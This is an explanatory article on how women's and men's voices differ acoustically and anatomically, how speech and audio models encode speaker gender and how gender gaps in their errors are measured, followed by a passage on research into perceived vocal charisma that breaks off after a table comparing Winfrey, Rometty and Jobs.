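# Gender differences in voice and gender bias in speech and audio models

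## What does a speech model take from a voice, and how is a gender gap measured?

Speech and audio models take in recorded sound or produce it. Some turn speech into text. Others translate it, check whether a caller is who they claim to be, estimate a speaker's emotion, or hold a spoken conversation. Women's and men's voices differ on average, and for at least two decades researchers have asked whether these models work equally well for both.

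A recurring argument in that research is that models make more errors on women's speech, or treat women differently, because women's voices differ from men's in pitch and resonance and the training recordings contain fewer women. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "common assumption" that unbalanced training data cause gender bias. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, supports the premise about data, reporting that broadcast news and web recordings favour male speakers. The evidence that models make more errors on women's speech is mixed. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of English and French in which speech recognisers did better on men, and studies of Dutch and English in which they did better on women. Testing the argument requires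 knowing what part of a voice reaches a model and what counts as a gap.

### The source and the filter

Phoneticians explain the voice as the product of a source and a filter, an account that *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (Fitch, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. The source is the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two small pieces of tissue, open and close rapidly and release puffs of air. The number of openings per second is the fundamental frequency (F0), measured in hertz (Hz). In ordinary adult speech it is between about 80 and 300 Hz. The puffs also carry energy at whole multiples of F0, called harmonics, so a voice with an F0 of 100 Hz has harmonics at 200, 300, 400 Hz and so on.

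The filter is the air in the throat, mouth and nose. It resonates at certain frequencies, the formants, and lets through the harmonics that lie near them while damping those in between. Moving the tongue, lips or jaw shifts the formants, and the positions of the lowest ones determine which vowel a listener hears. The length of the vocal tract constrains the whole series. For a uniform tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, the nth formant lies at

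(2n − 1) × c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second. A tube of 17.5 centimetres has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A tube of 15 centimetres has them at roughly 583, 1,750 and 2,917 Hz. Real vocal tracts are not uniform tubes, so real formants depart from these values, but a shorter tract still means higher formants that lie further apart.

In speech, source and filter vary more or less independently, so a speaker can combine a high F0 with low formants. Similarly, a cello and a violin can play the same note but sound different because the cello's larger body resonates at lower frequencies. F0 is distinct from pitch, which is what a listener perceives. A bad phone line may cut out F0, but the listener still perceives the right pitch from the remaining harmonics.

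The pitch of the source affects how well anyone can observe the filter. A voice at 100 Hz has ten harmonics up to 1,000 Hz, and a voice at 200 Hz has five. Formants show only at frequencies where there is sound, so a higher voice reveals their shape at fewer points. Fitch and colleagues compare dense harmonics to the pixels of a high-resolution photograph.

Intensity is the physical strength of a sound, measured in decibels, which people hear as loudness. It is hard to compare across recordings because the distance and angle of the microphone and the echo of the room all alter the signal, as *Voice analytics in the wild* explains. In *Development and evaluation of a voice dataset for voice therapy exercises*, the developers of a voice-therapy app decided to tell users whether they were louder or quieter than before, instead of giving absolute decibel values. A difference in recorded intensity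 between female and male speakers may therefore be partly due to where they sat relative to the microphone.

Jitter is small irregularity in timing from one vocal-fold cycle to the next, and shimmer is small irregularity in strength. *A pilot study on the acoustic effects of a pseudo-palatal plate* defines local jitter as the average absolute difference between neighbouring cycle lengths, divided by the average cycle length. At an F0 of 200 Hz a cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so an average difference of 0.05 milliseconds gives a jitter of 1%. Shimmer is calculated the same way, using the height of each cycle instead of its length. Both contribute to what people call a rough voice. *The effect of sexual orientation on voice acoustic properties* notes that F0 affects the plain values of both measures, and adds versions that adjust for it. Comparisons of women's and men's plain jitter values therefore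 partly reflect differences in F0.

Prosody, finally, is the melody, loudness, timing and emphasis of speech, apart from the words.

### What reaches the model

The oldest way to represent a voice for a model is as a list of measurements that a researcher has chosen. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) used the software openSMILE to extract F0, the first formant and four mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, and averaged each one over each word. The choice of measurements determines which gender cues reach the model. This list includes F0 and a formant but not jitter or shimmer, so a model that learns from it cannot use jitter or shimmer directly.

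Many systems have used only these coefficients. To compute them, a program cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 20 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. It adds up these strengths within a couple of dozen bands, which are spaced on the mel scale to imitate human hearing and so are narrower at low frequencies. It then takes logarithms and condenses the result into about 13 numbers. These describe the smooth outline of the spectrum, where the formants show, but blur the closely spaced harmonics. Engineers have therefore long treated them as a description of the filter alone.

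MFCCs do retain some information about the voice source, though not much. Bezerra, Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Revisiting MFCCs*, took 50 sentences spoken by one woman and one man and calculated how uncertain F0 remains once the coefficients are known. They then shuffled the F0 values 100,000 times to break any link with the coefficients, and the uncertainty was never as low as with the real values. They found the same for energy and voicing (whether the vocal folds are vibrating). Even with the coefficients known, F0 was as hard to guess as a draw from 104 equally likely values for the woman and 77 for the man. Because the study had only one speaker of each sex, this difference can't be generalised to women and men.

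A spectrogram keeps far more detail than the coefficients do. It plots time along one axis and frequency along the other, and shows energy as brightness. Most modern recognisers start from a mel-spectrogram, a version with mel-spaced frequencies. *Can a Machine Distinguish High and Low Amount of Social Creak* (2024), a study of creaky voices, found that the mel-spectrogram gave the best average accuracy across seven classifiers, and attributes this to the coefficients compressing the spectrum too heavily. A spectrogram contains the harmonics, the formants and their movement over time, so a model has every major gender cue available.

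Conti and colleagues studied which cues determine the speaker's grammatical gender when systems translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. "I have become a student", for example, needs a masculine or feminine form in these languages. The researchers masked small regions of the spectrogram and checked whether the choice flipped. The regions that mattered were spread across frequencies, and the first two formants counted for more than pitch (F0). The analysis covers only the 37–47% of examples in which masking up to a fifth of the most relevant regions flipped the gender, so the systems could use different cues in the rest. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) found that a modern speech recogniser also relied mainly on the first two formants to identify vowels, and that the regions it used matched the formants better in men's vowels than in women's. The study does not establish whether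 that mismatch causes errors.

The most recent form of input is the internal representation of a self-supervised speech model, which learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech before engineers adapt it to a task. Recorded sound passes through an encoder and then through 12 to 48 layers, each of which turns every short slice of sound into a list of around a thousand numbers. People did not design these numbers and cannot interpret them directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the speaker from them.

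*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 self-supervised speech models. The probes identified the speaker's labelled gender about 99% of the time and did well at every layer. They classified pitch as high, normal or low with 92–94% accuracy, performing best in the early layers, but reached only 67–73% for energy. The same speakers could appear in the training and validation recordings, which inflates these figures somewhat, but the models still clearly encode gender.

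A speech model can encode a speaker's gender without relying on it to transcribe speech. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) examines wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two self-supervised models adapted for transcription. In the last layers, gender information was concentrated in the first and last slices of each recording, which were often silent. Krishnan et al. then erased from every layer the information a linear classifier could use to tell women from men. The early layers recovered most of it, but the final layers could not. On audiobook recordings, wav2vec 2.0's error rate barely changed, from 2.76% to 2.77%, while HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%. Krishnan et al. describe the effect as slight in most cases, which is fair for wav2vec 2.0 but understates HuBERT's 40% relative increase in errors.

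Gender cues can also be lost when engineers join a speech model to a text model. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) probed two translation systems for speaker gender before and after the adapter, the component that converts speech representations into a form the text model accepts. The score fell from 90 to 61 in one system and from 68 to 54 in the other, where guessing scores about 50 and 100 is perfect. The second system gave female speakers the correct feminine form 14% of the time and male speakers the correct masculine form 90% of the time. An older system that kept the cue got 79% of the women's forms right. This compares only three systems, but it suggests that removing gender information may not make a system fairer.

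### Counting errors and comparing them

The standard measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says "she sold the red car yesterday" and the transcript reads "he sold red car yesterday evening". One word is wrong ("he"), one is missing ("the") and one is added ("evening"), so the WER is three errors over six spoken words, or 50%. Researchers often count characters instead of words for languages such as Japanese, where word boundaries are ambiguous.

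Systems that answer yes or no need a different measure. A speaker-verification system scores how closely a voice matches a stored one and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more impostors but locks out fewer customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms (accepted impostors) and misses (rejected customers) are equally frequent. Computing the EER separately for women and men evaluates each group at its own best threshold, whereas a bank typically uses one threshold for everybody. Two groups with the same EER can therefore have quite different error rates at the bank's threshold. To address this, Lin and colleagues describe a family of measures that track the gap between groups across the full range of thresholds.

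Other models output a number, such as a rating of how excited a speaker sounds. The usual score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and true values. Because the differences are squared, a few large misses dominate the score. If a model misses by 1 on one recording and by 3 on another, the mean squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

Given an error E for each group, the gender gap comes in two versions:

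absolute gap = E(female) − E(male)

relative gap = 100 × (E(female) − E(male)) / E(male)

With this order of subtraction, which Attanasio and colleagues use, a positive gap means that the model does better on men. They chose the relative gap because recognisers make far more errors in some languages than in others. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the same relative gap can represent very different absolute gaps. If the relative gap is 10% and the WER for men is 2%, the WER for women is 2.2%, an absolute gap of 0.2 points, or one additional error in 500 words. If the WER for men is 20%, the WER for women is 22%, an absolute gap of 2 points, or one additional error in 50 words.

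Averages also don't show how many recordings are transcribed too badly to use. Attanasio and colleagues assumed that a transcript with a WER above 20% is unusable. By that measure, the recogniser Whisper failed on 40% of women's recordings and half of men's in Arabic. In Dutch, it failed on the same share for both groups.

Some gaps are noise. Clips from one person resemble each other, so a thousand clips from ten women carry much less information than a thousand clips from a thousand women. Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole speakers, not single clips, to estimate how uncertain a gap is. The number of speakers can be very small. Attanasio and colleagues counted 14 male and 20 female speakers in the Yoruba part of Common Voice, a large volunteer collection of read sentences.

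### Who counts as a female speaker

A voice reflects both sex (the body, including the length of the vocal tract) and gender (identity and the social expectations that go with it). Studies that include transgender speakers, reviewed by Attanasio and colleagues, show that social factors influence which part of their pitch range people use and how they pronounce vowels and sounds such as "s".

Datasets rarely separate the two, and their labels come from different sources. Contributors to Common Voice declare their own gender and may choose "Other". Speakers in Fleurs, another multilingual set of read sentences, chose between "Male" and "Female". Labels for VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, come from the Parliament's website. Those in the translation corpus MuST-C are based on the pronouns that speakers declared. Chiu and colleagues used recordings that annotators had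 labelled by hand. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 66 open speech corpora, in which over a third gave no speaker gender and none mentioned non-binary speakers.

Lin and colleagues consider it unfair to use software to guess gender from a voice, however accurate the software, because this imposes a binary label that many people reject. Filling in missing gender labels this way also distorts the measurement. If the software labels a woman with a deep voice as male, the measured gap compares voices that sound female with voices that sound male, and the women with the least typical voices are left out of the group being studied.

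### Worse service and stereotyped treatment

"Bias" covers two complaints that call for different evidence. One is lower accuracy, as when a recogniser gets more of a woman's words wrong and she spends time correcting them or gives up. Lin and colleagues class this as an allocative harm, because the system distributes something useful unequally. The other is stereotyped treatment, a representational harm. Their examples include voice assistants that companies shipped with female voices by default and scripted as helpful, and speech synthesisers that pick a female voice when the prompt mentions a nurse. A system could transcribe women and men equally well and still stereotype them.

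Some failures are both at once. When a translation system puts a woman's words about herself into the masculine, she has to correct the text, and the masculine form is again treated as the norm. Conti and colleagues traced this default to the part of the system that generates text. Masculine forms made up on average 68–72% of the occurrences of the relevant words in the training text, and without the audio, the system strongly favored the masculine. With the audio, the more accurate of their models often overrode this preference. In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine forms it produced were the rarer form of that word in training. A shortage of feminine words in the training text may therefore be enough to produce the default, even without a shortage of female voices.

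Error rates cannot measure stereotyped treatment when there is no single correct reply. Researchers instead give a model the same words in a female and a male voice and compare its replies. Recordings of different people differ in many ways besides gender. Converting one recording into another voice keeps the words and timing more consistent, but Lin and colleagues caution that conversion changes more than gender and leaves audible or measurable traces, so the model may reply differently because of the processing.

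## How do women's and men's voices differ, and by how much?

Women's and men's voices diverge mainly at puberty, when testosterone enlarges the male larynx and lengthens the male vocal tract. The larger larynx lowers F0, and the longer tract lowers the formants. Speakers also learn habits that make them sound more like women or men. Recording equipment can shrink or even reverse the measured difference.

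### The larynx

Two scale factors account for most of the difference between male and female larynges. The membranous part of the vocal folds, which vibrates, is about 1.6 times as long in men as in women, and this ratio largely determines the difference in fundamental frequency (F0). The second factor, 1.2, relates to the overall size of the larynx and affects airflow, how widely the folds swing, and sound power.

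In NCVS's *Factors Influencing Fundamental Frequency*, a tutorial from a voice research centre, the vocal fold is an ideal string. The frequency of such a string is

F0 = (1 / 2L) × √(σ / ρ)

where L is the vibrating length, σ the tension per unit of cross-section and ρ the density of the tissue. With equal tension and density, a fold 1.6 times as long vibrates 1.6 times more slowly. A typical female F0 of 200 Hz then becomes 125 Hz, which is the tutorial's typical figure for men.

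Scans of living people give smaller ratios. El-Anwar, Awad and colleagues (2025), in *Laryngeal Dimensions*, measured 100 larynges by computed tomography and found average fold lengths of 18.4 millimetres in men and 15.3 in women, a ratio of 1.2. The measurements in *Ultrasonographic measurement of glottal area*, from 85 men and 32 women breathing quietly, come to about 24 and 18 millimetres, a ratio of roughly 1.3. The scans may include the rear end of the fold, which contains cartilage, while the factor of 1.6 excludes it. If the vibrating part differed by a factor of only 1.2, the string formula would put men's voices at 167 Hz, far above what studies measure, so something besides length would have to lower them.

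The effect of vocal fold length is hard to isolate in real larynges because longer folds also tend to be thicker and may differ in stiffness. *Contribution of laryngeal size to differences between male and female voice production* (Zhang, 2021) used a three-dimensional computer model to test 216,000 combinations of fold length, thickness, depth, stiffness, starting gap and air pressure from the lungs. The lengths were 6, 10 and 17 millimetres, typical of children, women and men. Length accounted for 31% of the variance in F0, more than all the other settings combined. Thickness, the vertical extent of the surfaces that meet, accounted for another 6%, with thinner folds vibrating faster. The string formula does not account for this effect. Depth made almost no difference.

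Thickness mattered most for how the folds close. Thick folds stay shut for a larger share of each cycle, which weakens the first harmonic relative to the second. The level of the first harmonic minus that of the second, called H1–H2, was higher in the model's female larynx than in its male one. Because the model had no throat or mouth, and all larynx sizes went through the same ranges of stiffness and pressure, these differences come from the size of the larynx alone.

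Listeners use both F0 and H1–H2 to judge a speaker's gender, but they rely more on F0. In *Effects of laryngeal manipulations on voice gender perception*, Zhang, Zhang and Kreiman played 1,000 simulated voices to 11 people, who judged each one male, female or unclear. In a regression on these judgements, F0 had a standardised weight of 0.75 and H1–H2 one of 0.11. H1–H2 mattered more at intermediate F0s, where listeners were often unsure about a low-pitched voice with a female-like H1–H2. Listeners judged some voices unclear even though their F0 was well inside the female range. All the simulated voices had male fold length and a male vocal tract, so the experiment can't show how much the formants contribute.

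### The vocal tract

The average vocal tract is about 16.9 centimetres long in men and 14.1 in women. Treated as uniform tubes, these would have a first formant, c/4L, of

men: 350 / (4 × 0.169) ≈ 518 Hz

women: 350 / (4 × 0.141) ≈ 621 Hz

The second formant would be three times as high as the first, at about 1,553 Hz for men and 1,862 Hz for women. Every formant would be 20% higher in women.

The ratio between women's and men's measured formants varies. Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, recorded British students reading nine words with different vowels. The table gives averages over all nine words for 14 women and 17 men, with standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely speakers vary around the average.

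| Formant | Women, mean (SD) | Men, mean (SD) | Women higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 648 Hz (92) | 473 Hz (46) | 37% |
| Second | 1,925 Hz (101) | 1,620 Hz (88) | 19% |
| Third | 2,917 Hz (155) | 2,609 Hz (127) | 12% |
| Fourth | 4,090 Hz (193) | 3,509 Hz (237) | 17% |

The uniform-tube model fits the average spacing between formants better. This spacing was 1,182 Hz for the women and 1,022 Hz for the men. In a uniform tube the spacing is c/2L, so these values correspond to vocal tracts of 14.8 and 17.1 centimetres, close to the anatomical averages. Individual formants also depend on how people shape their mouths. Cartei and colleagues filmed the speakers and found that the women opened and spread their lips more than the men, which may explain part of the large difference in the first formant. Software that multiplies all of a man's formants by one factor would therefore not produce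 a typical woman's vowels.

### How much fundamental frequencies overlap

Published F0 values vary with the speakers and the task. In *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, Glover and Duhamel (2022) sent recorders to adult smokers in New Zealand and measured the vowel in "path" from a passage the smokers read aloud at home. In *Standardization of acoustic measures for normal voice patterns*, de Felippe, Grillo and Grechi (2015) recorded non-smokers holding a vowel in a sound-treated room at a Brazilian university. In *Individual differences in human voice pitch are preserved from speech to screams*, Pisanski, Raine and Reby (2020) recorded British drama students reading a sentence.

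| Study | Speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glover and Duhamel | One vowel in a read passage | 189 Hz (SD 29), 16 speakers | 123 Hz (SD 28), 13 speakers |
| Cartei and colleagues | Nine read words | 202 Hz (SD 23), 14 speakers | 108 Hz (SD 14), 17 speakers |
| de Felippe and colleagues | Held "a" | 206 Hz, 20 speakers | 120 Hz, 20 speakers |
| Pisanski and colleagues | One read sentence | Range 148–260 Hz, 23 speakers | Range 81–153 Hz, 28 speakers |

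Among the drama students, the two groups overlapped only between 148 and 153 Hz. If F0 follows a bell curve in each group, the best dividing line would misclassify roughly 12% of the New Zealand speakers but only about 0.5% of Cartei's students, based on the standard deviations in those samples. The New Zealand men were aged 19 to 81, and a single vowel is a noisier measure than an average over nine words. Smoking also tends to lower F0, which may be why these women had the lowest average of the three.

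These figures describe ordinary speech, and most people can reach much higher frequencies. *Predicting Achievable Fundamental Frequency Ranges in Vocalization Across Species* cites measurements of four women and three men, in which the women covered roughly 130–800 Hz and the men 100–500 Hz. People use these higher frequencies when expressing strong emotion. When Pisanski and colleagues asked their students to scream in fear, the women averaged 433 Hz higher than the men, a difference several times as large as in ordinary speech.

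The gap was smaller when Glover and Duhamel interviewed the same participants by phone. The women averaged 171 Hz and the men 133 Hz, a difference of 38 Hz instead of 66 Hz. By the same bell-curve estimate, about 31% of each group would fall on the other group's side of the dividing line. Both the channel and the speaking style were different, since the participants were answering questions over a phone instead of reading into a recorder. The measured vowels also came from different words, "car" and "start".

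A comparison of held vowels helps separate the effect of the phone from that of speaking style. Six participants recorded the vowels by phone and 23 used the recorder. F0 did not differ significantly, but the third formant was 829 Hz lower by phone and the fourth was 1,020 Hz lower. With only six phone recordings, this is weak evidence about F0, but it is consistent with speaking style having caused most of the change in F0. The phone clearly caused much of the change in the formants, and it distorted the comparison between women and men. The women's third formant was higher than the men's in the readings (2,764 vs. 2,512 Hz) but lower in the interviews (1,855 vs. 2,010 Hz). A model that receives telephone audio gets this altered signal.

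Two participants were non-binary and at different stages of a hormone treatment likely to affect F0. They averaged 157 Hz in the readings, between the women's and men's averages, with a standard deviation of 51 Hz. Their voices differed so much that the average describes neither person well, but it does show the kind of information lost when a dataset has only two gender labels.

Women also have a reputation for more melodious speech, but here the result depends on the scale. A voice that moves between 100 and 150 Hz covers 50 Hz, and one that moves between 200 and 300 Hz covers 100 Hz. Listeners hear the two movements as about equal, because pitch perception follows ratios. Phoneticians therefore often use semitones:

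range = 12 × log₂(highest F0 / lowest F0)

Women's and men's voices both have a pitch range of 7 semitones. Cartei and colleagues cite a review of 40 years of research in which differences between women's and men's pitch ranges disappeared or reversed after conversion to semitones. In their own recordings, women varied their pitch (F0) more than men did, relative to their average pitch, when reading a sentence or a passage, but not when reading single words.

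### Are men louder?

Anatomy suggests that men's voices should be louder than women's. In Zhang's simulations, longer vocal folds, like men's, let more air through at a given lung pressure and so produced more sound. To reach a given loudness, smaller folds had to press together harder, which may help explain why women more often develop growths such as nodules on their vocal folds. But speakers choose how much effort to use, so the simulations do not show how loud women and men are in conversation.

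Measuring the level of a voice at different frequencies requires a room without echoes and calibrated microphones at a known distance. Hopkins, Graetzer and Seiffert (2026), in *Sound power of speech between 63 Hz and 20 kHz*, recorded six women and six men, all native speakers of British English, reading 720 sentences each in their normal speaking voice. Sixteen microphones stood one metre from the speaker's mouth in different directions. They compared the levels in bands a third of an octave wide.

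Hopkins and colleagues found that men's voices were stronger in the bands at 100 and 125 Hz, and that only men produced measurable sound at 63 and 80 Hz. A voice has no harmonics below its F0, so most women's voices have little energy in these bands. Women's voices were stronger in the 800 Hz band, by about 3 decibels directly in front of the mouth and about 2 decibels in total sound power across all directions. An increase of 3 decibels is a doubling of power. The study found no other difference between 200 Hz and 4 kHz, and no statistically significant difference from 5 to 20 kHz. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that one average spectrum can reasonably represent both sexes from 160 Hz upwards.

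A comparison of six speakers per group could easily miss a difference of a decibel or two, because individuals vary so much. In two earlier studies that Hopkins and colleagues review, the overall level of a single sentence had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 decibels across speakers. There is little support here for the claim that men are generally louder. Men's voices extend to lower frequencies, which is a difference in spectrum more than in loudness.

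Even a real difference of 3 decibels would be hard to find in ordinary recordings. Without echoes, moving a microphone from distance r₁ to distance r₂ lowers the level by

20 × log₁₀(r₂ / r₁) decibels

Moving from 20 to 28 centimetres away from the microphone lowers the measured level by about 3 decibels, as much as the whole difference at 800 Hz. De Felippe and colleagues placed their microphone 5 centimetres from the mouth, while Pisanski and colleagues placed theirs at 150 centimetres so that the screams would not overload it. By the formula, the same voice would measure about 30 decibels louder in the first set-up than in the second.

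Gain, the amplification a recorder applies, also changes the level, and many devices adjust it automatically while people speak. An audio file therefore does not preserve the original level unless someone has calibrated the equipment. A constant gain leaves the balance between frequencies intact, so the 100 and 800 Hz differences are more likely to survive recording than any difference in overall loudness.

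### Roughness and breathiness

The evidence is much less consistent for jitter and shimmer than for F0. For a held "a", de Felippe and colleagues found an average jitter of 0.62% in women and 0.49% in men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average shimmer was 0.22 decibels in both groups. An earlier Brazilian study they cite reported a much wider gap in jitter, 0.85% in women and 0.37% in men.

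Part of the disagreement comes from software. Among the studies that de Felippe and colleagues compare, men's average shimmer on the same vowel ranges from 0.13 to 2.37 decibels, an eighteenfold difference that variation among healthy voices can hardly explain. They conclude that each analysis program needs its own norms. The type of speech also affects the measurements. In the New Zealand recordings, jitter across all participants averaged 0.54% for held vowels, 1.10% for readings and 1.49% for phone interviews. These differences are several times as large as the one between Brazilian women and men.

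Whether women or men show more jitter can depend on whether a study reports it as a percentage of the cycle or in milliseconds, because women's cycles are shorter. At the Brazilian women's average F0 of 206 Hz, a cycle lasts 4.86 milliseconds, and 0.62% of that is 0.030 milliseconds. At the men's 120 Hz, a cycle lasts 8.34 milliseconds, and 0.49% of that is 0.041 milliseconds. The women's vocal folds thus vibrated less regularly relative to the length of the cycle but more regularly in absolute time.

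Breathiness is the sound of air leaking through vocal folds that do not close fully. Zhang and colleagues note that women's folds often leave a gap at the back, which gives the voice a breathy quality that many people associate with women. The higher H1–H2 in the simulated female larynx is also consistent with a breathier voice. But a breathy voice should have a lower ratio of harmonics to noise, and de Felippe and colleagues found a higher ratio in women (10.9 decibels) than in men (9.6 decibels), a statistically significant difference. They suggest that men more often speak with incomplete closure, the opposite of what the simulations predict from men's thicker folds.

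The two results may be compatible, since H1–H2 describes the balance among harmonics and the other measure describes noise. The speakers in Brazil also chose how to hold the vowel, so habit may have affected their results but not those from the simulated larynges. On present evidence, it is plausible that women's voices are breathier on average, though some standard measures do not detect the difference.

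### Anatomy and habit

Children provide the clearest evidence that some of the difference is learned. Girls and boys have nearly the same vocal anatomy before puberty. Yet studies reviewed by Cartei and colleagues found that boys had lower formants and that listeners could identify the gender of children as young as four. Boys may round their lips or lower the larynx slightly, either of which lengthens the vocal tract.

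Adults can make similar adjustments on request. Cartei and colleagues asked 15 women and 17 men, none of them trained, to read in their normal voice and then to sound as masculine and as feminine as possible. In the word-reading task, the women lowered their F0 from 202 to 186 Hz when trying to sound masculine, and the men raised theirs from 108 to 152 Hz when trying to sound feminine. This reduced the difference between the groups from 95 to 33 Hz. The women also narrowed their formant spacing from 1,182 to 1,131 Hz, and the men widened theirs from 1,022 to 1,080 Hz, which reduced the difference from 160 to 51 Hz.

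Imitation therefore closed about two thirds of both gaps, but only when each group tried to sound like the other. People did this on purpose for a few minutes, so the result does not show that habit produces two thirds of the everyday difference. The remaining third is not a strict anatomical limit either, since trained speakers might go further. Cartei and colleagues estimated that most of the changes in formant spacing were too small for listeners to notice reliably, whereas the changes in F0 were large enough.

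Comparisons between countries suggest that speaking habits differ too. One study put American men at 119 Hz and Polish men at 138 Hz. Yamazawa and Hollien (1992), in *Speaking Fundamental Frequency Patterns of Japanese Women*, recorded 32 Japanese and 24 American women reading standard passages, and the Japanese women had the higher F0 in every condition. They attributed this mainly to language structure, because Japanese uses pitch to distinguish words. Van Bezooijen (1995), in *Sociocultural Aspects of Pitch Differences between Japanese and Dutch Women*, examined a social explanation, that Japanese women raise their pitch to project an image of feminine powerlessness.

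Different groups of women may also differ in body size, so several researchers have studied bilinguals, who use the same larynx for both languages. Graham (2013), in *Revisiting f0 Range Production in Japanese-English Simultaneous Bilinguals*, recorded five women and five men who had grown up speaking Japanese and English. Their pitch was higher in Japanese, by 26 Hz for the women and 11 Hz for the men. Because the men's pitch was also higher, Graham favours the linguistic explanation over the social one. Graham measured pitch at selected points in each sentence, and only the starts and peaks were higher in Japanese, while the low points hardly differed.

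*Bilinguals Produce Pitch Range Differently in Their Two Languages* (Passoni, de Leeuw and Levon, 2022), a larger study, found the reverse in 29 women and 12 men who had learned Japanese first and English later. Averaged over whole sentences, their F0 was higher in English, by 14.6 Hz among those living in London and 8.2 Hz among those in Tokyo. The researchers tentatively attribute this to speakers feeling less sure of themselves in their second language, since stress and doubt tend to raise pitch. In Muta's *Cross-Cultural & Crossgender Speaking Fundamental Frequency Study*, five of six women used a higher pitch in Japanese and five of six men used a higher pitch in English, but the Japanese text was a children's story and the English one a semi-scientific passage.

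In the bilingual studies, people's pitch changes with the language they speak, but the results conflict on which language is higher. Differences in proficiency, reading material and the choice of measuring points could each explain this. Passoni and colleagues also found variation within each sex. Women who reported more masculine traits on a questionnaire spoke English with a lower F0, by about 11 Hz for each point on a seven-point scale. Among the 12 men, those who reported more feminine traits also had lower voices, contrary to the stereotype. All these shifts are much smaller than the difference between the sexes, which was 102 Hz in the same study, about four times the largest shift, Graham's 26 Hz.

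## Do listeners find women less charismatic than men who speak in the same way?

Researchers who study charismatic speech often state that women sound less charismatic than men even when they speak equally well. The evidence is thin. The study they cite assumed the male advantage instead of testing it. In a controlled experiment, a virtual woman and a virtual man gave the same business pitch and did equally well, but charisma did not affect the measure of success either.

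### How researchers measure perceived charisma

Researchers measure perceived charisma by asking listeners to rate speakers. For *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?* (2020), Yang, Huynh and colleagues played 20-second clips to 97 online workers, who rated each speaker from 1 to 5 on charisma and 17 other traits. Charisma ratings correlated most strongly with ratings of liveliness, enthusiasm, persuasiveness and confidence. The raters agreed only loosely about charisma, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.296 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Earlier studies found values from 0.22 to 0.31. One listener's rating is a poor guide to how others will hear the same speaker, so researchers average ratings from many listeners.

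Words affect the ratings too. Yang and colleagues found that speakers who asked questions got higher ratings and speakers who talked about their own feelings got lower ones. Playing people speeches in languages they do not understand is one way to remove this influence. UCLA Health's *Got charisma?* describes how the voice researcher Rosario Signorello did this with recordings of politicians.

Yang and colleagues found that voices earned higher ratings when they were louder, faster, more varied in pitch and higher-pitched for the speaker's gender, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.57. They judged pitch by comparing each speaker's F0 with an American average of 119 Hz for men or 210 Hz for women. In *Female Speakers Benefit More Than Male Speakers From Prosodic Charisma Training*, Niebuhr, Tegtmeier and Schweisfurth (2019) add that emphatically stressed words also help, while hesitations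 and long phrases hurt.

Niebuhr and colleagues describe an "overdose" threshold for each vocal cue that helps a speaker seem charismatic. Raising F0 or speaking faster makes a speaker more charismatic up to that threshold, but ratings drop sharply beyond it. The effect of a cue also depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which male lecturers seemed more charismatic when they spoke slowly and kept their pitch within a narrow range.

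The vocal cues associated with charisma may also differ by gender. In Yang and colleagues' ratings, both women and men were rated more charismatic when their pitch varied more, but intensity correlated with charisma only among women, and average pitch and speaking rate only among men. With 30 clips per gender, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a cue's correlation can be significant for one gender and fall just short for the other. The paper reports no test of whether the correlations differ between women and men.

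Speakers who raise their pitch to sound charismatic may seem less competent, because listeners associate low voices with competence. In *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders*, Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki (2015) had people choose between higher- and lower-pitched voices of imaginary candidates. People picked the lower voice as the more competent 61–62% of the time when the candidates were men and 71–76% of the time when they were women. They also voted for the lower voice more often, and this preference was again stronger when the candidates were women. Raising pitch to sound charismatic may therefore reduce a woman's perceived competence more than a man's.

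### Winfrey, Rometty and Jobs

Novák-Tót, Niebuhr and Chen (2017) reasoned in *A gender bias in the acoustic-melodic features of charismatic speech?* that if listeners favour men, a woman who seems as charismatic as a man must be doing more with her voice. They compared Oprah Winfrey, the television host and media executive, and Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, with Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, using about 20 minutes of speech from the middle of each person's keynote talks. All three had a reputation for charisma in the press and in research papers.

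Eighteen English-speaking students at a Danish university listened to at least three minutes of each of the three speakers and ranked them from most to least charismatic. The average ranks were all close to 2, and no difference was statistically significant. Novák-Tót and colleagues concluded that the speakers were similarly charismatic. But by a rough calculation, 18 rankings could detect only differences of about half a rank or more. The students may also have recognised the speakers, who are famous.

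| Measure | Winfrey | Rometty | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled hesitations, such as "um" | 10 | 13 | 35 |
| Silent hesitations | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| All hesitations | 13 | 25 | 41 |
| Emphatic accents | 131 | 81 | 119 |
| Syllables per second | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Energy relative to the word "so" | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

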